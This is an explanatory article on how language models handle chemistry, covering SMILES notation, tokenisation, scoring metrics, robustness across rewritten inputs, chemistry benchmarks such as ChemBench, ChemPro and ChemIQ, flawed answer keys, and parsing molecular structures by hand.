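# Robustness and reasoning of language models in chemistry

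## Molecules as text, and how a model's chemistry is scored

Large language models are programs that learn from huge collections of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets them answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. Chemists use them to estimate the properties of compounds, predict the products of reactions, plan syntheses and propose new molecules. General-purpose models, such as those behind ordinary chatbots, do well on chemistry exams, but they can miscount the rings in a molecule or change an answer when someone writes the same molecule another way.

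Researchers who study the *robustness* of these models test whether a correct answer stays correct when they change the input without changing the chemistry. Those who study *reasoning* check whether the model has read the molecule's structure correctly and whether the steps it writes on the way to an answer are chemically possible. Both lines of work start from the fact that a molecule is a three-dimensional object, but the model usually receives it as a line of characters.

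### The molecular graph and its SMILES string

Chemistry software stores a molecule as a *molecular graph*, with atoms as points and bonds as lines between them, much like a school textbook drawing. In the version used by Daylight, a chemical software company, each atom is labelled with its element, charge and number of attached hydrogens, and each bond is labelled as single, double, triple or aromatic. Aromatic bonds are those of rings like benzene, where the electrons spread round the ring instead of sitting in fixed double bonds. The graph of aspirin, C₉H₈O₄, has 13 atoms besides hydrogen. Six are carbons that form a ring, and the other seven make up an ester group and an acid group attached to neighbouring ring carbons.

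SMILES, short for Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System, is a way of writing this graph as one line of text. David Weininger published its rules in 1988. Aspirin comes out as

`CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`

A person or program writes such a string by starting at one atom, following the bonds and recording each atom reached.

| Piece | Meaning in aspirin |
|---|---|
| `C` | A carbon with three hydrogens, which the reader fills in from carbon's four bonds |
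| `C(=O)` | The next carbon, with a double-bonded oxygen as a side branch in brackets |
| `O` | The oxygen that links this group to the ring |
| `c1` | The first ring carbon: lower case for aromatic, and a 1 to open a ring |
| `cccc` | Four more ring carbons |
| `c1` | The sixth ring carbon: the second 1 joins it to the atom with the first 1 |
| `C(=O)O` | The acid group |

SMILES strings leave out single bonds and most hydrogens. A line of text has no loops, so the writer cuts one bond in each ring and puts the same digit on both ends of the cut, as Daylight's *SMILES* explains. In aspirin, the two carbons marked 1 are bonded to each other but sit six characters apart in the string. In a large molecule with several rings, the gap can run to dozens of characters, and a reader who loses track of one digit ends up with a different compound.

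### One molecule, many strings

The rules do not fix where the walk begins or which branch comes first. The chemical database Mol-Instincts lists aspirin as `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(O)=O`, with the two oxygens of the acid group in the other order. Starting from the acid end gives `OC(=O)c1ccccc1OC(C)=O`. The digit is also arbitrary, so both 1s could be replaced with 7s.

There is also the *Kekulé form*, in which the writer drops the lower-case letters and puts in alternating double bonds:

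`CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O`

Here the ring has a single bond between the two carbons that carry the side groups, but one could equally put a double bond there and shift the other bonds around the ring. Depth-First's *Writing Aromatic SMILES* (2021) explains, using the similar ring difluorobenzene, that software has to treat the two versions as the same molecule even though they are different graphs.

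Databases need one string per molecule, so programs *canonicalise*. They number the atoms by a procedure that depends only on the graph, then use the numbers to choose where the walk starts and which way it turns. Daylight's software converts four ways of writing ethanol (`OCC`, `C-C-O`, `C(O)C` and `[CH3][CH2][OH]`) to `CCO`. Shuffling the numbers gives *randomised* SMILES. A figure in *Randomized SMILES strings improve the quality of molecular generative models* shows three walks over aspirin's 13 atoms, one in canonical order and two in randomised order.

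The standard tool for this work is RDKit, a free chemistry toolkit that reads SMILES, canonicalises them, counts rings and compares structures. Most researchers who test language models on molecules use it to check the answers. The canonical form of a molecule depends on the program, however. RDKit's string for aspirin is the lower-case one above, while an online list titled *Canonical SMILES* has the Kekulé form. Heidenreich (2026), in *Where to cut, how deep*, fixed a single RDKit version for this reason. A developer can remove the dependence on notation by passing every input through one canonicaliser. *SAT* (2026) found unchanged predictions on all 13 of its property tasks with this step in place. Molecules that people type into a chatbot rarely go through this step.

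Many molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, which SMILES distinguishes with `@` and `@@`. Both `N[C@@H](C)C(=O)O` and `N[C@H](C(=O)O)C` represent the amino acid L-alanine. The symbol shows whether the neighbours of the central carbon run anticlockwise or clockwise *in the order the string lists them*, so swapping two of them in the string means the same molecule needs the other symbol. A model that treats `@@` as a fixed label for left or right will be wrong about half the time.

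The *IUPAC name*, a molecule's systematic name under the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, does contain a fixed label for handedness. L-alanine is (2S)-2-aminopropanoic acid, where S gives the handedness at carbon 2. Aspirin is 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid, where the 2 gives the position of the acetyloxy group relative to the acid. Nam, Sun and Jung (2026) explain in *Molecular Strings for LLM Reasoning* that a name consists mostly of whole chemical groups linked by position numbers and word endings, while a SMILES string consists of single atoms linked by bond symbols and ring digits. A language model can read a name more or less as ordinary language, as *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026) observes. However, a small change to the molecule can rearrange the whole name.

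### Tokens and reasoning models

A language model does not receive separate letters. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into *tokens*, chunks from a fixed vocabulary. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single symbols and keeps merging the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary is full. For a general-purpose model that mostly means frequent in English and in computer code, and the cuts follow suit. Kalamkar, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Tokenization Bottleneck*, show what the tokeniser of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, does to `COC(=O)c1ccc(C)cc1`, a ring with an ester and a methyl group:

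`C` · `OC` · `(=` · `O` · `)c` · `1` · `ccc` · `(C` · `)` · `cc` · `1`

The first carbon of a ring can share a token with a closing bracket, but in toluene, `Cc1ccccc1`, it shares one with the methyl group. The same chemical structure can therefore be split into different tokens depending on the characters next to it, a problem that *FORGE* (2026) also describes. Adding chemical fragments to the vocabulary reduced the median length of strings in Kalamkar and colleagues' collection from 41 tokens to 10.

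Other cutting methods exist, and they do not all learn the same pieces. Heidenreich trained byte-pair encoding and its main alternative, Unigram-LM, on the same molecules, starting from the same basic symbols, and the two shared at most about 16% of their combined learned pieces. The study trained no language models, so it does not show which set of pieces works better.

*Reasoning models* are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Many have a setting for how much they write, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing that setting. Nam and colleagues, for example, ran GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, at four levels from none to high. Limits on output length also affect how to interpret a score. In *ChemDIRT*, Inae, Gunn and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models zero-shot, which means without worked examples in the prompt or training on the task's own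 data. They allowed 256 tokens to models that write out their reasoning, which at 41 tokens a molecule is enough for about six SMILES strings and no words. Low ChemDIRT scores for reasoning models may therefore reflect the token limit as much as the models' ability in chemistry.

### Scoring a molecule or a number

When the answer is a molecule, the strictest score is *exact match*. The grader canonicalises the model's string and the reference with the same program and checks that the results are identical, so a correct molecule in an unusual spelling still passes. Names must first be converted to structures. On the ChemDIRT task of naming a molecule from its SMILES, 72% of the names produced by the chemistry model ChemDFM-R converted back to the right structure, but only 52% matched the reference name letter for letter. Comparing the names as plain text would therefore have wrongly rejected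 a fifth of the model's answers.

Exact match gives no credit for a near miss. For that, chemists use *fingerprints*, lists of structural features that a molecule either has or lacks. If one molecule has *a* features, another has *b*, and they share *c*, their *Tanimoto similarity* is

T = c / (a + b − c)

that is, the shared features divided by all the features that occur in either. It runs from 0 to 1. Suppose aspirin has 40 features on some list and a wrong answer also has 40, of which 38 are the same. Then T = 38/42, or 0.90.

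Such cases are easy to find. Moving aspirin's ester group one place along the ring gives `CC(=O)Oc1cccc(c1)C(=O)O`, which keeps the formula, the ring, the ester, the acid and most of the features. But it is a different compound, and its similarity to aspirin does not make it a partly correct answer for a chemist who wanted aspirin.

The ChemDIRT results show this pattern on a larger scale. Inae and colleagues gave models 100 written descriptions and asked for the molecule each one described. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, had an exact-match rate of 0.28 and a mean similarity of 0.926 on MACCS keys, a fixed list of 166 structural features. Correct answers have a similarity of 1, so if every answer entered the mean, the wrong ones must have averaged (0.926 − 0.28)/0.72, or about 0.90. On Morgan fingerprints, which record the surroundings of each atom and are stricter, the same calculation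 gives about 0.67 for the same molecules, so a similarity score means little unless the fingerprint is named.

Similarity scores can also hide an improvement. Kalamkar and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model further on chemistry text, and its exact matches on 4,062 reaction questions rose from 2 to 201, but its mean Morgan similarity stayed at 0.44. Similarity helps tell a near miss from nonsense, but exact match is the score to look at first when the task is to name a reaction's product.

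Numerical answers, such as a solubility, are scored by *mean absolute error*, which is the average size of the gap between prediction and measurement over the n questions.

MAE = (1/n) Σ |predicted − measured|

Mean absolute error is easy to read because it has the same units as the quantity being predicted, but a few extreme answers can inflate it. On ChemDIRT's 113 questions about solubility in water, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, had a mean absolute error of about 540, averaged over four wordings of the prompt. The scale is logarithmic, and nearly all organic compounds fall between about −12 and 2, so the error of 540 presumably comes from a handful of extreme answers and is a poor guide to the typical one.

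### Robustness, consistency and the worst case

All of these scores grade one answer to one version of a question, but defining robustness requires several versions. Let x be a question with the correct answer y, f(x) the model's answer, and T a set of rewritings that leave the chemistry unchanged, such as a randomised SMILES string, a Kekulé form, an IUPAC name or a new wording of the request. The model is robust on x if f(t(x)) = y for every rewriting t in T. *MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026), a test of structure reading that uses RDKit to check answers, justifies this requirement on the grounds that the choice of string should make no difference to a model that really works from the structure.

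Testers can't try every rewriting of a question, so they take N questions and write K versions of each. c(i,j) is 1 if the model answers version j of question i correctly, and 0 if not. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets out most of the measures below, and the pairwise formula for consistency comes from *Agent Identity Evals* (2025).

An example shows how they differ. Two invented models each answer ten yes-or-no questions, and each question comes in four versions. Model A gets six questions right in every version and the other four wrong in every version. Model B gets two questions right in every version and the other eight right in only two versions each. For four of those eight, the original version is one of the two it gets right.

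| Measure | Definition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original version | (1/N) Σᵢ c(i,1) | 60% | 60% |
| Average accuracy over versions | (1/NK) Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i,j) | 60% | 60% |
| Consistency | Share of pairs of versions with the same answer, averaged over questions | 100% | 47% |
| Disagreement rate | Share of questions with at least two different answers | 0% | 80% |
| Worst-case accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ c(i,j) | 60% | 20% |

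An ordinary benchmark would give the two models the same score because it has only one version of each question. A chemist could learn which kinds of question Model A fails on and avoid them, but whether Model B answers correctly depends on how the chemist happened to write the molecule. Outside chemistry, Faghih and colleagues found gaps of this kind in 13 real models. Rewording usually changed accuracy by less than five points, yet in the worst case 47% of the question sets contained conflicting answers.

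Consistency alone is a poor target, because a model can be perfectly consistent without having learned any chemistry. ChemDIRT has four sets of yes-or-no questions about drug-like molecules, including one on whether a drug failed clinical trials for toxicity. ChemLLM, a model trained for chemistry, got the same score under all four wordings of every set, and so did a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On each set, the two models' scores add up to 1 (for example, 0.905 and 0.095 for toxicity, and 0.230 and 0.770 for passage into the brain). Most likely, each model gave every molecule in a set the same label, and the two models gave opposite labels.

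Worst-case accuracy is also imperfect, because adding versions of a question can lower it but never raise it. A model that is right 95% of the time on each version, independently, would pass all four versions of a question 81% of the time and all twenty only 36% of the time. Two worst-case figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of versions. Chance also affects the score, because most models pick their words partly at random and may answer the same prompt differently on a second run. Faghih and colleagues switched this randomness off, while Bartmann and colleagues left it on and averaged three runs per question.

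Testers also need to check that the versions of a question are equivalent. Faghih and colleagues used one language model to write and check the paraphrases and a second to filter them further. Human annotators agreed with the result in 92% to 98% of cases, so a few apparent failures may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning. For SMILES strings the check is exact, because RDKit canonicalises both strings and matching outputs mean the molecule is the same. Testers only have to watch for questions whose correct answer depends on the string itself. For example, some MolecularIQ questions ask for the positions of particular atoms, counted along the string, so a model that repeated its old answer after the string was rewritten would usually be wrong.

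## What chemistry exam scores measure

An exam tests a small sample of what a candidate can do, and the examiner infers the rest. This works fairly well for people. A student who can recite the rules for storing chemicals has usually also learned to read a structural formula, because the same course taught both. Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read, and they can learn to recite the storage rules without learning to read a structural formula. A model can therefore outscore chemists on an exam and still fail at tasks that most chemists find routine.

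### ChemBench: models against chemists

The most detailed comparison with human chemists comes from Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*. Their benchmark, ChemBench, has 2,788 questions. They curated 1,039 by hand from sources such as university exams and question banks, and used programs to help generate the other 1,749 from sources such as chemical databases. At least two scientists besides the original curator reviewed each question.

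Nineteen volunteers answered questions from a subset of 236 through a website. The questions came in random order, and the volunteers could not skip any. For part of the subset, they could use web search and ChemDraw, a program for drawing molecules, but not a language model or another person's help. For the rest, they had no tools. Of the 16 who described their background, 13 were doctoral students with a master's degree, two were past their first postdoctoral job, and one had a bachelor's degree.

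The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, got almost twice as many questions right as the best of these chemists. Many other models beat the chemists' average, and the open model Llama 3.1 405B came close to the leading commercial ones. The team also tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and PaperQA2, a scientific literature search system from the research organisation FutureHouse. Newer models have since replaced all of these language models, so the scores show how models performed in 2024.

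Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* covered an early version of the study and reported that models beat chemists in every topic area. The published paper limits its claim to the average over all questions. That average favours generalists, because a polymer chemist loses marks on toxicology questions that wouldn't come up at work. The "best chemist" is the best of 19 volunteers, most of them doctoral students.

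Even the best models did poorly on some topics. One type of question asks how many signals a molecule gives in a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum, where hydrogen atoms in different surroundings show up separately. The answer depends on the molecule's symmetry. Para-xylene, `Cc1ccc(C)cc1`, has ten hydrogens but only two signals, because its two methyl groups are equivalent and so are its four ring hydrogens. In the SMILES string the methyl groups look different, since one opens the string and the other is in parentheses. o1-preview answered 22% of these questions correctly. The volunteers saw a drawing of each molecule, but the models got only the string, which made their task harder.

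Mirza and colleagues also checked whether the models did worse on more complex molecules, as one would expect if they worked from the structure. They found no such correlation, and suggest that the models relied on a molecule's similarity to those in their training data. This evidence is only suggestive, because a large symmetrical molecule can be easier than a small irregular one.

The gap between the models and the volunteers was largest on safety questions from a German certification exam on the law of dangerous chemicals. GPT-4 scored 71%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61% and the volunteers 3%. But the models did poorly on chemical safety as a whole, so their scores on this exam are a poor guide to their knowledge of the subject. The volunteers' score is also hard to interpret, since blind guessing on ordinary four-option questions gives 25%. ChemBench gives no marks for partly correct answers,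 which may explain the low score if many of these questions had several correct options.

In a separate test, the team showed models 1,000 pairs of compounds and asked them to choose one from each pair for an early drug-discovery project. Medicinal chemists had already judged the same pairs and agreed with each other reasonably well. The models often matched the chemists' choices no better than chance.

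### Stated confidence

Wrong answers would do less harm if a model's stated confidence showed users which ones to doubt. Mirza and colleagues asked several models to rate, from 1 to 5, their confidence in answering each question correctly. A well-calibrated model is right more often at each higher rating, but most of these models were not well calibrated.

On seven questions about the safety of compounds, GPT-4 gave a confidence of 1 for the only one it got right and 4 for the six it got wrong. This sample is too small to prove much on its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better calibrated overall, but on questions about hazard pictograms, the warning symbols on chemical containers, its average confidence was 2.0 for right answers and 1.83 for wrong ones. That gap is too small for a user to tell right answers from wrong ones.

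### Harder questions

*ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026) sorts about 4,100 school-level questions into four tiers by source. The hardest tier comes from JEE Main, the entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The table gives multiple-choice scores on that tier for the strongest small model and two OpenAI models.

| Tier | Source | Questions | Falcon3 7B | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
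| Easy | Online quizzes | 795 | 92% | 95% | 97% |
| Medium | Indian textbooks, grades 9–10 | 335 | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| Challenging | Indian textbooks, grades 11–12 | 665 | 70% | 84% | 85% |
| Difficult | JEE Main, 2020–2024 | 2,315 | 58% | 71% | 76% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 13 points across 45 models between the last two tiers, although the entrance exam follows the same syllabus as the textbooks. Baranwal and Vyas conclude that the errors come from questions that combine several steps, unit conversions and conditions, rather than from gaps in topic knowledge. That is plausible, but the shared syllabus doesn't prove it, because examiners can separate strong candidates with obscure facts as well as with long calculations. Organic chemistry had the lowest average in the hardest tier, at 50%, compared with 88% in the easy tier.

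Baranwal and Vyas also argue that larger models will not remove this weakness. The newest commercial models they tested were o1 and o3-mini, so their study provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. Results from the end of 2025 already count against their argument. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in physics, chemistry and biology with two public sets of questions. Former olympiad medallists and national team coaches wrote the 100 short-answer questions in the Olympiad set. Researchers, from doctoral candidates to professors, wrote the 60 questions in the Research set, 20 of which are in chemistry. Each Research question should take an expert at least three to five hours.

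Across all three subjects, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad set and 25% on the Research set. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on the Olympiad set. Models did better on chemistry than on the other two subjects in both sets. These are launch scores, and the companies have since released newer models. Human experts did not take the test, so the scores cannot show whether a model does better than a chemist.

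In one chemistry problem from the Olympiad set, the solver has to name five compounds in a reaction sequence, using clues rather than a list of options. The first compound has an aromatic five-membered ring with one side group and a molar mass of 96.08 g/mol, and it can be made from five-carbon sugars. Furfural, C₅H₄O₂, fits all of this, and a solver can confirm the guess by adding up atomic masses, but real research problems seldom come with such checks.

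GPT-5 grades each answer in the Research set against a ten-point rubric, and seven points is a pass. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) shows a graded answer about phthalocyanines, a family of dyes. The answer earned 2.5 of the six points shown, including three half points for statements that were too general. Full marks on the other four points would have raised its score to 6.5, which is still below the pass mark. A reader without the rubric could easily have thought the answer was good, because it is fluent and covers the expected headings, from absorption spectra to reactivity.

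### Guessing and averaging

About 91% of ChemBench is multiple choice, which lets a model score without knowing the answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share p of the questions and guesses the rest among k options. Its expected score s is

s = p + (1 − p)/k, so p = (ks − 1)/(k − 1)

Correcting for guessing among four options lowers Falcon3 7B's score on the hardest ChemPro tier from 58% to 44%, and o1's from 76% to 68%. Eliminating wrong options before guessing can raise a score further. One ChemPro question, on the product of a reaction of 2-iodo-3,3-dimethylbutane, offers "3,3-dimethyl-2-butene" as an option. That molecule cannot exist because one of its carbons would have five bonds, so counting bonds narrows the choice to three options. Baranwal and Vyas use the question as an example of model failure, in which the model picked the impossible molecule.

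An average score depends on how much each group of questions counts. On ChemPro, o1's multiple-choice average is 89% if the four tiers count equally, but 83% if each tier is weighted by its number of questions. o1-preview's overall ChemBench score likewise hides its 22% on NMR signals, so it would mislead a chemist who wants help with NMR spectra.

### Recall of published answers

Old exam questions are often on the web with their answers. When test material gets into a model's training text (*contamination*), the model may repeat an answer it could not have worked out. Models tended to score higher on ChemBench's textbook-style questions than on some of its program-generated questions. Contamination could explain this, but the textbook-style questions may also be easier.

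Test makers try to prevent or detect memorisation of their questions. Mirza and colleagues put a *canary string*, a fixed piece of marker text, in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. This works only if developers do the filtering, and it doesn't cover copies of the original exams elsewhere on the web. Baranwal and Vyas looked for signs of memorisation in GPT-4o, partly by cutting questions short and checking whether the model could complete them. They found possible exposure for about 8% of ChemPro, but a check on one model is weak evidence about the other 44. The exam papers are public and a model can memorise a worked solution with several steps, which weakens their argument that entrance-exam questions are hard to memorise because they need several steps.

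OpenAI asked its contributors for new questions and held back more than 500 of the roughly 700 it collected. If a later model scores much higher on the public questions than on the hidden ones, its training data probably included the public ones. For questions about a molecule's structure, test writers can also guard against this by choosing molecules that no exam has used and computing the answers with a program.

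Recalling facts is still part of a chemist's competence, and the models tested in ChemBench often lacked the facts they needed. PaperQA2's literature search did not fix this, probably because the missing facts were in specialised databases such as PubChem, which the volunteers also consulted, rather than in research papers.

### Wrong answer keys

A score also depends on the answer key being right. The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, about 7% of them in chemistry. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors explain that each question was first tried on several leading models, and that only questions the models got wrong went on to human reviewers.

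Questions with wrong answer keys are more likely to pass this filter, because a model that solves one correctly will not match the key. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions, or 19%, passed. If, hypothetically, 4% of the attempts had a wrong key, nearly all of them would pass and make up about 4/19, or 21%, of the remaining questions. The organisers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full, so many such errors could survive review.

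In 2025 FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI analysis to compare the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam with the published literature. It found that about 29% of them were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI responded with their own review, which used several reviewers per question. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, when a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. The two organizations estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam. They argue that a single reviewer can miss an old paper that establishes the correct answer, and that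 some questions rest on a contributor's own laboratory work, which a literature search cannot confirm.

The first argument is fair and explains much of the gap between the two audits. The second is weaker, because if only the contributor can confirm an answer, a model's failure to match it is poor evidence against the model. Even the lower estimate is large. If the experts were right about all 18%, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 82% on that subset.

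Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work at Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models, corrected the exam more fully in *HLE-Verified*. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all of the 1,143 had wrong answer keys, because the team also repaired unclear questions. Eight leading models gained 7 to 10 points on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer key had been wrong, so the errors had made the models look worse than they were. The gains may be slightly too large, because the team used models' own answers as one of its checks. They also cover all subjects, not chemistry alone.

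Wrong answer keys also distort tests of confidence. Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or key, so some answers marked as confident mistakes were probably correct. GPT-5 may therefore be less severely overconfident than its score of 25.3% and calibration error of 50% on the original exam suggest.

ChemPro has similar problems on a smaller scale. Baranwal and Vyas print four examples of model failure, including a question about how many moles of electrons are in 2 moles of fluoride ions. The answer key gives 2.0, which includes only the extra electron on each ion. A fluoride ion has ten electrons, so the correct answer is 20. The model's answer was also wrong, but a model that answered 20 would have got no credit. Another question is about the total number of atoms in three chromium compounds. The key, 18, is correct, but only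 because two errors in the worked solution cancel out. It lists six atoms in CrO₂Cl₂, which has five, and five in CrO₅, which has six.

### Marking rules and refusals

Strict marking, like a wrong answer key, can lower a model's score. Commercial models refused some ChemBench questions, including some about cyanides, because of their safety rules. Mirza and colleagues note that these refusals make the scores slightly underestimate what the models know.

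ChemPro's scores for some newer models look too low to be accurate. Qwen3-8B got 13.8% on the hardest multiple-choice tier, where guessing would give about 25%. Qwen3-32B got 24.5%, while a model of the same size built on the older Qwen2.5 got 69%. A likely explanation is that the grading program often found no answer to mark. It searched for a letter under the heading "FINAL ANSWER", and a model that reasons at length can reach the limit of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens before it writes one. Baranwal and Vyas, however, read these results as support for their conclusions.

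Looser marking has its own cost. For numerical questions, Baranwal and Vyas report exact matches and also a tolerant score, which accepts an answer y′ in place of the reference y if

|y′ − y| ≤ 0.1 × (|y| + |y′|)/2

This allows for rounding, unlike exact matching. But it would also accept a pH of 7.6 when the correct answer is 7.0, a fourfold difference in acidity.

The choice of questions can also disadvantage particular models. OpenAI dropped or rewrote FrontierScience questions that its own internal models answered well, so Wang and colleagues expect the test to be biased against those models. GPT-5.2's one-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro may therefore understate the real difference.

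## Reading a molecular structure from text

Counting a molecule's rings, naming it and predicting how it reacts all require first turning a line of characters back into atoms and bonds. RDKit does this with fixed rules and almost never makes a mistake. A language model has to learn the rules from examples, and it can answer many questions correctly without applying them.

### Parsing aspirin by hand

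The table numbers the 13 non-hydrogen atoms in aspirin's string, `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`, from left to right, starting at 0 as most chemistry software does.

| Atom | In the string | Neighbours | Hydrogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `C` | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | `C` | 0, 2 (double bond), 3 | 0 |
| 2 | `(=O)` | 1 (double bond) | 0 |
| 3 | `O` | 1, 4 | 0 |
| 4 | `c1` | 3, 5, 9 | 0 |
| 5 | `c` | 4, 6 | 1 |
| 6 | `c` | 5, 7 | 1 |
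| 7 | `c` | 6, 8 | 1 |
| 8 | `c` | 7, 9 | 1 |
| 9 | `c1` | 8, 4, 10 | 0 |
| 10 | `C` | 9, 11 (double bond), 12 | 0 |
| 11 | `(=O)` | 10 (double bond) | 0 |
| 12 | `O` | 10 | 1 |

To fill in the neighbours, a reader first matches the brackets. The `(=O)` after atom 1 is a side branch, so atom 3 attaches to atom 1 and not to the oxygen inside the brackets. Then come the ring digits. The two 1s join atoms 4 and 9, so the ring consists of atoms 4 to 9. There is a simple check on this step. A connected molecule with A atoms and B bonds has

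R = B − A + 1

independent rings. Aspirin has 13 atoms and 13 bonds, so R = 1.

The number of hydrogens on each atom follows from the number of bonds its element forms, which is four for carbon and two for oxygen. Atom 0 has one neighbour, so it has three hydrogens. Each carbon in a benzene ring can bond to one atom outside the ring. For atoms 4 and 9, that atom belongs to a side group, and for atoms 5 to 8 it is a hydrogen. With the hydrogen on atom 12, the total is eight, which agrees with the formula C₉H₈O₄.

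Lower-case letters mark the aromatic atoms here, but in the Kekulé form the reader has to work out aromaticity by finding the ring, counting the electrons in its double bonds and applying Hückel's rule (a flat ring with 4n + 2 such electrons is aromatic). Aspirin's ring has three double bonds and so six of these electrons, which fits the rule with n = 1.

Alanine, unlike aspirin, has two mirror-image forms, labelled S (L-alanine) and R (D-alanine). To get the label from `@` or `@@`, a reader ranks the central carbon's four neighbours by the Cahn-Ingold-Prelog rules, which put nitrogen first, then the acid carbon, the methyl carbon and hydrogen. Viewed with the hydrogen pointing away, the other three run anticlockwise in rank order for S and clockwise for R. This is easy to get wrong, even in print. A table of examples in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* gives L-alanine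 as `C[C@@H](N)C(=O)O`, which is D-alanine.

### Ring digits that pair up wrongly

The errors of small models that write SMILES suggest which steps are hard. *SMolLM* (2026) describes tiny models that pass the text through the same layers once or several times. Bracket errors fell from 23.0% in models with one pass to 1.3% in those with two, and ring errors fell from 1.9% with two passes to 0.8% with four. Atoms with an impossible number of bonds were the last kind of error to disappear. In *Chemical Language Models for Natural Products* (2026), rings that were never closed made up 43% to 51% of the errors in invalid strings, and unmatched closing brackets made up 11% to 24%. These figures don't carry over directly to a chatbot reading SMILES, because the models are far smaller and write molecules instead of reading them, but reading also requires keeping track of the digits that mark ring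 closures.

RDKit rejects a string with an unclosed ring. It accepts one in which the digits pair up wrongly, as long as the result is a possible molecule. Suppose a model has to replace the fluorine in `C1CCC(F)CC1`, a six-membered ring, with the five-membered ring `N1CCCC1`. Pasting the new ring in place of the F gives

`C1CCC(N1CCCC1)CC1`

The outer ring is still open at the 1 after the nitrogen, so that 1 closes it. The string now describes a five-membered and an eight-membered ring that share a bond. The intended molecule has a six-membered and a five-membered ring joined by a single bond, and its string needs a different digit for the second ring: `C1CCC(N2CCCC2)CC1`. Both strings have the same formula and two rings, so counting atoms or rings doesn't reveal the mistake.

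*From Answers to States* (2026) describes a similar case with Qwen3.5-Plus. The model had to replace a fluorine with the same five-membered ring. It chose the right atom but reused the digit 1. According to its output, the product had seven rings, but RDKit counted nine. Reusing a digit does not by itself change the number of ring bonds, so the string may also have had another fault.

### Correct counts from shortcuts

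A correct count is weak evidence that a model has recovered the graph. A model can count aspirin's carbons by counting the letters C and c, and its rings by halving the number of ring digits. In other molecules, it must also exclude the C in `Cl`, which is chlorine. InChI, another standard text format for molecules, begins with the molecular formula, which gives the number of each atom. In *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, InChI was among the best formats for counting atoms with 12 of 16 models.

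Naming the right atoms this way is harder. In `C1CCC(N2CCCC2)CC1`, the six-membered ring consists of atoms 0, 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10, but a reader who lists every atom from the first 1 to the second also picks up the five atoms of the other ring. Guessing hardly helps either, because there are 1,716 ways to choose six of aspirin's 13 atoms. A guess at the number of rings in a drug-like molecule, by contrast, is often right. Aspirin is still an easy case, because its ring consists of exactly the atoms from the first 1 to the second, so a model could list them correctly without understanding much.

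### ChemIQ

*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) introduces ChemIQ, a benchmark built around this problem. It has 816 program-generated questions, all of which require a short written answer rather than multiple choice. The eight categories range from counting carbons to working out a structure from NMR data. The models had no chemistry software.

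Reasoning models of early 2025 (o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) got 50% to 57% of the questions right at their highest settings. Models without reasoning, such as GPT-4o, got 3% to 7%. On counting carbons alone, GPT-4o scored 4% and o3-mini between 70% and 92%, depending on how much it wrote before answering. Answers to individual questions varied more between runs than the average scores did. Over five runs, o3-mini at its high setting got 33% of the questions right every time, 38% only some of the time, and 29% never.

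Two of the tasks are hard to do without the graph. In one, the model must count the bonds on the shortest path between two marked atoms. o3-mini reached 89% on canonical strings, but its score fell by about 40% on randomised ones. The likely reason, Runcie and colleagues found, is that the canonical strings always began at one of the marked atoms, so the position of the other in the string often revealed the distance.

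In the other task, the model gets two strings for the same molecule and has to match up their atoms. o3-mini solved 56% of these problems, and GPT-4o solved none. o3-mini scored 62% when the two strings followed the same ordering rules from different starting atoms, and 50% when both were fully random. Strings that follow the same rules share longer runs of identical characters, which a model can match without using the bonds. Accuracy was also low for molecules with more than 20 non-hydrogen atoms, and many drugs are larger than that.

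o3-mini gave a correct IUPAC name for 39% of molecules without fused rings, which are rings that share a bond, and 9% of molecules with them. It numbered the positions on a single benzene or pyridine ring correctly at least 80% of the time, but only about 20% of the time on naphthalene and quinoline, which each have two fused rings. The numbering rules are also harder for fused rings, so these errors don't all come from misreading the string.

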